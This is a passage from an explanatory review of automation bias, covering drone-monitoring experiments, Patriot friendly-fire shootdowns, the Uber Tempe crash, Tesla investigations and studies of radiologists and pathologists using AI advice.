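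Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. According to Yamani's slides on the experiment, the researchers compared a perfect aid with aids that were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. People complied more with warnings from the miss-prone aid and relied more on silence from the aid prone to false alarms.

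After several false alarms, operators seem to learn that an alarm may mean nothing, while after a miss they seem to learn to keep checking even when there is no alarm. Both kinds of error lowered people's trust ratings by similar amounts, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown this difference in their habits.

Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* had described this pattern in 2006. But false alarms might affect people more only because they are easier to notice. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable and still found the pattern. However, their aids failed far more often than most real ones, and Yamani himself calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high.

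Distrust of one machine can spread to another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though the other never failed.

An analyst watching for targets will learn to dismiss a system that often gives false alarms, even when it is right. But if false alarms are very rare, the analyst will learn to act on every alarm and will seldom question the occasional mistake. The second problem is closer to what happened with Patriot.

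### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles to intercept them. According to MIT Technology Review, its operators see the computers' classifications as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself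 as friendly and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry listed a long series of contributory factors:

- The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which its crew did not know about.
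- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the instructions for flying without working identification equipment. But it found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules. US Central Command agreed, and in a passage FlightGlobal quotes, it described the shooting as "perceived self-defence".

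On 2 April, a battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to Central Command's findings, which a press report in the AI Incident Database relays, the battery notified a coordination centre, and the centre also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Adding a second group of people did not correct the error. (The second crew member in Skitka's simulator was no help either.)

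Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% share of engagements against friendly aircraft unacceptable. This figure comes from a small sample, and it covers only the times Patriot fired, so it doesn't show how often the system misclassified friendly aircraft that flew within its range.

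### Whether Patriot is a case of automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for the Patriot missile system, so that it fires unless a person stops it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should do more to choose targets, SpaceNews reported. But in some of the friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator's approval, and people died after the operator approved firing at a misidentified aircraft.

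The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, but it is less clear that they gave the machine more weight than the evidence in front of them warranted. Their second source, the identification query, appeared to confirm the classification, and the information that would have contradicted it was either missing or had never reached them. According to the inquiry, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. But it is hard to ask people to wait when they believe a missile is about to hit them and they have been trained to fire early.

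According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had weakened.

Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army acquired its software. He argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during development were central to the accidents, though he doesn't deny that human error played a part. The over-broad missile criteria support his argument. The Defense Science Board also found that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Either better criteria or a crew practiced at spotting false alarms might have saved the Tornado,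 so the two explanations are less opposed than they sound. An army that acted on only one would leave the other weakness in place.

The US Navy's Aegis system shows the opposite danger, that teaching people to distrust a machine does not help when the machine is right and they are confused. Aegis has similar automatic functions, but Kahn and colleagues describe how the Navy trained its crews to question the system and make more of the decisions themselves. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

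Such mistakes have continued. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both of the jet's crew members ejected safely. The misidentification alone does not show whether the ship's crew followed a machine's advice or overrode it.

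### Reports of AI-supported targeting

Official inquiries have documented the Patriot cases in detail, but there is much less evidence of that kind for the claims about newer AI systems. Holbrook and colleagues cite three examples from 2024 or shortly before. In one, the US Air Force had an AI "co-pilot" look for enemy missile launchers on a reconnaissance mission during a simulated strike. In another, the US Army was adding machine-learning software that picks out targets for an unmanned aircraft to destroy if a human operator agrees. Neither shows that a person wrongly accepted AI advice in combat, but the Army's arrangement has the same basic form as Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a person confirmed at least one wrong target.

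The third example is an allegation about an ongoing war. Holbrook and colleagues write that the Israel Defense Forces reportedly used AI to automate the targeting of suspected enemy operatives for bombing in densely populated areas. In April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its software is a tool for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

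The dispute is partly about how much that examination involves. The file shows the same signature whether an analyst approved a target after studying separate intelligence or because the software suggested it. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how long analysts spent on each target, what else they looked at, and how often they rejected a suggestion. A low rejection rate would not prove overreliance, since analysts would also reject few suggestions from a very accurate system. The investigator would also need an independent check of who the targets were, which is hard to get in a war. Holbrook and colleagues warn that the results look better than they should if an armed force assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

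## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, and the driver has to notice when it is about to go wrong. The driver gets no recommendation to accept or reject. The crew of a Patriot missile system in automatic mode has much the same job, since the system acts unless somebody stops it. Researchers can't score this task by comparing first and final answers, because drivers never give a first answer, and one who does nothing may be watching closely or not watching at all.

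Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving (FSD), the car controls speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. An employee who supervises an experimental driverless car must watch the road the whole time, just like a Level 2 driver.

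### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its driving software on a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel. The car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

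| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above | Down |
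| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Down |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | On the road, since about 1 second before impact |
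| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software | On the road |

The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Every time her classification changed, the software dropped the record of her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. As she walked across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or heading the same way as the car. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

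The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came about 23 minutes earlier on the same stretch of road and had no consequences.

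The woman becomes visible on the dashboard video only two seconds before impact, but investigators who returned at the same hour of night found that people could see much further than the video suggests. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond in time to prevent the crash. This was an omission error, because the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, and the operator did not notice the hazard in time herself.

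### The safeguards Uber had removed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing failures by Uber, the state of Arizona and the pedestrian. Several of Uber's decisions had removed safeguards that might have made up for the operator's lapse.

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But closed-course tests by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also found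 that a standard model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber's software had weaker emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second to check that the hazard was real or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. If the braking it was allowed to use still could not prevent the crash, it slowed the car only gently. Uber chose this design so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms.

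Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber made occasional checks and caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage.

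Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left almost no protection except the operator's attention. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and the Volvo's emergency braking. It also installed cameras that sent an alert when an operator looked away for several seconds.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

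### Why attention falls when a system rarely fails

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Looking away usually has no consequences. Suppose a car needs help once every 3,000 miles and its driver looks away a third of the time. On average, the driver will travel 9,000 miles before a failure happens while they are looking away, and until then their experience will suggest that looking away is safe.

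Better automation does not necessarily make supervised driving more dangerous overall. If the same car needed help only once every 30,000 miles, a driver who never looked at the road would miss one failure in that distance, still fewer than before. But that driver would miss every failure, so the company could no longer count the driver as a safeguard.

People also tire of watching for something that rarely happens, but that probably doesn't explain the Tempe operator's behaviour, because she had placed her phone in the console before the drive and was looking towards it before she reached a public road. More likely, she had learned over many shifts that she could look away safely, having completed that route 73 times with the software driving. One person's glances on one trip can't show how much of her behaviour the automation caused, though, since people also use their phones while driving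 ordinary cars.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the problem 35 years earlier, mainly with industrial plants in mind. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

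Bainbridge cited vigilance studies to argue that even highly motivated people can watch a source of information for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the machine because it decides better than a person, it is also unclear how the operator should judge which of its decisions are acceptable.

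Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice, so an expert who has been monitoring one for months may perform like a beginner. The task also needs more skill than normal, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over. The expert also lacks a picture of what has been happening. Operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver who looks up from a phone may have only a second.

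Her suggested remedies included regular time at the controls, practice on simulators, and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. She warned against adding artificial failures to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting the system. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge argued from existing studies and examples, and did not measure how quickly people lose these abilities. Her point about attention applies more directly to the Tempe crash than her point about skill, since nothing suggests that the operator had forgotten how to brake. Drivers of consumer cars still do some of the driving, which should slow their loss of skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument with case studies from three fields and found that technology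 had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### How long it takes to take back control

Takeover time usually means the interval between a car's signal to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times differed greatly between studies and situations.

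| Situation | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 520 cases from the research literature | 2.72 s on average (range of means 0.69 to 19.79 s) |
| 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers | 1.14 s on average (0.83 to 3.10 s, depending on the manufacturer) |
| Younger drivers, urgent, light traffic, no other task | 2.58 s |
| The same, with a phone conversation | 2.76 s |
| Younger drivers, urgent, dense traffic, no other task | 3.52 s |
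| The same, with a phone conversation | 3.66 s |
| Younger drivers, not urgent, reading | 3.61 s |
| Older drivers, not urgent, reading | 4.33 s |

Dense traffic added about a second to takeover time in these examples, while talking on the phone added less than 0.2 seconds. What drivers do with their eyes and hands seems to matter more. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people took over sooner when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task. They were also quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration.

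Designers can't rely on the average time, because a minority of drivers take much longer. An earlier warning helps, but Liang and colleagues caution that drivers may treat a very early one as a false alarm.

The operator in Tempe could respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the car announced that its software was disengaging. But an alarm when the software recognised the emergency would have come too late, because that was 1.2 seconds before impact and the car needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop. Only earlier recognition or automatic braking could have made up for her inattention.

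In most takeover studies, drivers receive a request to take control, but a Level 2 driver often has to notice the problem without one. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They measured danger by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds.

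In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The car typically took about two seconds to stop closing or return to its earlier margin, so the danger may still be growing after the driver has begun to respond.

These figures don't show that automation made the drivers slower, because the study has no matching sample of ordinary driving. A person driving manually also keeps closing on the car ahead until the brakes take effect. The study uses only recorded takeovers, so it leaves out the times a driver should have taken over but didn't.

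Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 cases in which a car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, the recorded data omitted that vehicle, showed it late or did not match the video. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but they do show why drivers can't assume the system has registered everything they can see.

### Investigations and verdicts

The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of crashes involving Level 2 cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. More recent federal investigations have focused on Tesla.

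The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into how well FSD works in fog, sun glare and dust. One of the four crashes that prompted it killed a pedestrian. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, the investigation now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA has evidence of crashes in which the system did not warn drivers of poor visibility in time. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA has upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which means it has enough information to suspect a real and significant safety problem, though it has not yet established a defect.

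A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and that NHTSA had 62 complaints by December. Many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla has responded, to regulators and in court, that it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene.

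That is relevant to who is legally responsible, but it is weak evidence that drivers will be ready. Telling the students in Skitka's study to check every directive had no reliable effect on their errors, and Uber's operator had three weeks of training and was not allowed to use her phone.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The Tesla was on Autopilot and its driver was reaching for a dropped phone when the car killed a 22-year-old woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

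Crash reports have a similar limitation. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal filings, but regulators had redacted the records. Even with the full records, researchers would need to compare the number of crashes with the miles driven, and evidence that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

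### Whether assisted driving is safer overall

Tesla says that assisted driving is safer overall, and publishes figures showing that its cars travel further between crashes with the assistance on than with it off. The claim could be true despite the cases above, because investigators don't see the crashes that the system prevents. But a simple comparison of miles per crash can't establish it, because drivers choose when to switch the assistance on.

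In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and driver assistance changes neither rate. If assisted cars drive 90% of their miles on motorways, they will crash 1.3 times per million miles overall. If unassisted cars split their miles equally between motorways and cities, they will crash 2.5 times. Assistance would then appear to prevent almost half of crashes, although it prevents none. Assisted cars would still look safer if assistance raised the crash rate by 20% on both kinds of road, because their overall rate would be only 1.56 per million miles.

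A fair test of supervised automation would compare similar drivers in the same models, on the same roads and in the same conditions. Ideally, a manufacturer would enable the system for a randomly chosen group of owners, leave it off for the rest, and count all crashes in both groups, whether or not the system was on. This would include crashes just after a driver takes over, when Wang and Zhou found that safety margins often keep shrinking. Both groups should have automatic emergency braking, which can protect people without taking over the driving. Otherwise, the manufacturer could credit supervised automation with preventing crashes that emergency braking alone would have prevented.

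## Radiologists and endoscopists who read images with AI

Radiologists can check AI advice against the scan itself and, unlike drivers of partly automated cars, usually have more than a second or two to do so. They are also specialists, whereas most participants in the cockpit and drone experiments were students or members of the public. If expertise and good evidence protect people from wrong advice, they should protect radiologists.

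### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

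| Radiologists | Right when the AI rating was right | Right when the AI rating was wrong | Right over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The planted ratings were right in 70% of the 40 cases, so the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying them. The inexperienced radiologists scored about as they would have by following the rating four times out of five, whether or not it was right. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly rated images wrong.

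Sánchez's (2026) review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats results from simulated reading tasks like this one as signals rather than demonstrated effects. One weakness is that the radiologists never rated the same images without advice. If the 12 wrongly rated mammograms were harder than the others, the radiologists would have got some wrong anyway.

A smaller experiment with brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI marks for possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, the AI marked harmless features. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, and with it, in only 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced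 readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so the lack of change among the very experienced may be luck. But difficult images can't easily explain the drop among inexperienced readers, who read the same scans both times.

### Pathologists and a model's real mistakes

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working model's own errors rather than planted ones, so the researchers did not choose how often or how badly it failed. The 28 participants all worked in pathology, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with the model's estimates in view. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

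Laboratories need this percentage to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Direct DNA sequencing requires 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They then looked for cases in which the model was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone but was wrong with the model's help. They found 38 such cases among the 560 AI-aided estimates, which gives the 7% they report as the rate of automation bias.

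The 7% figure understates the chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. The 560 estimates include those where the model was right and those where the pathologist was wrong to begin with, and none of these could have counted towards the 38. In the invented example of 100 yes-or-no cases at the start, the person gave up 6 of the 10 right answers that the AI disputed, which is 60%, but Rosbach's definition would put the rate at 6%.

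The model did reduce the mean error of the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists switched from the wrong side of the 25% line to the model's correct side in only 29 cases, compared with the 38 in which they switched from the correct side to the wrong one. Estimates can move closer to the truth on most images and still cross the line in the wrong direction on a few.

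Some of those 38 switches may have had little to do with the model. People who assess the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25% by chance. The unaided round always came first, and nobody did both rounds without the model, so the experiment can't show how many switches would have happened anyway.

Time pressure did not change the number of overturned judgements, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report it only as a description. The evidence that people relied on the model more when hurried is better. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically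 significant difference.

That scale is a variant of the weight of advice, but it ignores the direction in which the answer moved. If a pathologist first estimates 40, the AI estimates 60 and the final answer is 30, the ordinary weight is −0.5, because the answer moved away from the advice. The variant gives 0.25, which looks like mild reliance. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the pathologist's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

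They describe this as a moderate anchoring effect. But someone with an independent adviser of about equal skill would be right to move about halfway towards the adviser's estimate, so a weight of 0.44 is not by itself a sign of bias. More worryingly, the pathologists also moved towards the model when it was further from the truth than they had been, though by less than when it was closer. Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the model less. That would protect them from bad advice, but it could also lead them to disregard some good advice.

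### Sweden's screening trial

The largest randomised trial favours using AI in screening, although these experiments, taken alone, would suggest keeping it out. The trial, MASAI, ran in Sweden's national breast screening programme and compared AI-supported reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. It randomised 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

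The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. A single radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two radiologists read each one that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the image, as Lund University explains.

Screening that finds more cancers is not necessarily better, because the extra ones might be harmless and it might still miss dangerous ones. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Sánchez's review gives the results.

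| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not become meaningfully more common with AI, and it did, but it did not show that they became rarer. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%.

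The two cancer rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would probably have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how many of the extra cancers were of each kind. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though the difference is small.

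Screening programmes that use AI in other ways have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women when using AI. The study was not randomised, so the radiologists or the women in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

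*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's result before they read the images. The AI therefore could not influence their first reading, but it could still send a woman's images to the meeting where radiologists settle doubtful cases. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

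### How screening can improve while AI misleads readers

Part of the explanation is how often the advice is wrong. The radiologists in Dratsch's study got a wrong rating on 30% of the test images. In Swedish screening, more than 990 women in 1,000 have no cancer, and the AI correctly gives most of them a low score, so a reader who follows it without much thought will seldom be wrong.

A trial like MASAI also measures only the net change in how many cancers radiologists find. Suppose that in every 100 women with cancer, radiologists without AI would find 74. With AI, they find ten cancers they would have missed, because the AI marks them. They also miss three they would have found, because the AI gave a low score and they looked less carefully, or because nobody read the images a second time. The total is 81, close to MASAI's figure. The trial's result would be the same if they gained 20 and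 lost 13, or gained seven and lost none. Each woman was in only one of the two groups, so no one can identify a cancer missed in the AI group that standard reading would have caught.

Such losses are possible. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested that version on past Norwegian examinations. Transpara gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of those that appeared later as interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read each of the other 55%, and would have seen its lower score. Sánchez also reviews evidence that readers' accuracy falls sharply when the AI misses a cancer. Some interval cancers are invisible at the time of screening, though, so a second reader would not have found all of them.

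A health service can reasonably adopt AI based on these results, even if some readers would do better without it on particular images. Improving the overall result further requires identifying those images, which takes an experiment in which the same radiologist reads the same case with and without AI advice.

### Why good predictions did not improve diagnoses

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom they paid through the companies that employ them. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability that each condition was present, and with or without the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI's estimate was based only on the X-ray. Some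 radiologists read the same case under all four combinations, at least two weeks apart, and others read each case first without the AI and then with it.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, such as a biopsy, so five senior chest radiologists also assessed every patient. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel.

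By that standard, the AI outscored 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient who had a condition and one who didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the condition about 85% of the time. The best possible combination of its prediction and a typical radiologist's own judgement would have done so 88% of the time. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to them, but their diagnoses were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, in contrast, brought their probabilities about 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

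The average combines gains and losses in accuracy that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw that the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when they saw an intermediate probability. Seeing the AI's prediction also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

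A person who combines evidence correctly can't do worse, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistake, using a formula for how people revise a probability:

log-odds with advice = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without advice)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist already knows. For a radiologist who combines the two correctly, b and d both equal 1. If b is larger than d, the radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgement, and if b is smaller, they give it too little.

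The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. That alone could not have made anyone worse off. A radiologist who underweights the AI adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision they change is one they ought to change. The harm came from also treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, when it was based on the same X-ray and partly repeated what the radiologist had already taken into account.

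An invented case shows how the two mistakes interact. One in ten patients like this one has the condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no information and the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as fresh evidence multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. One who counts the shadow twice but gives the AI only half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies by two and gets 47%, which is still much too high and could lead to a follow-up the patient doesn't need.

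So a radiologist who generally gives an AI too little weight can still give it too much in a particular case. This makes Agarwal's result easier to reconcile with Dratsch's, where readers followed wrong ratings more often than not. The tasks also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite rating, while Agarwal's saw a probability, which is easier to discount.

### Letting one party decide

If people are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own judgment, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate who should decide it, aiming to keep both diagnostic errors and the cost of radiologists' time low. The choices were the AI alone, a radiologist who does not see the prediction, and a radiologist who does. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist without the prediction.

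When the AI's prediction is confident, involving a radiologist adds cost and may add little accuracy. When the prediction is uncertain, the radiologist's judgement and the clinical history are useful, but seeing the prediction tends to make that judgement worse, so it is better to withhold it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the calculation would assign many more patients to a radiologist with AI, so the result supports training radiologists as well as dividing up the work.

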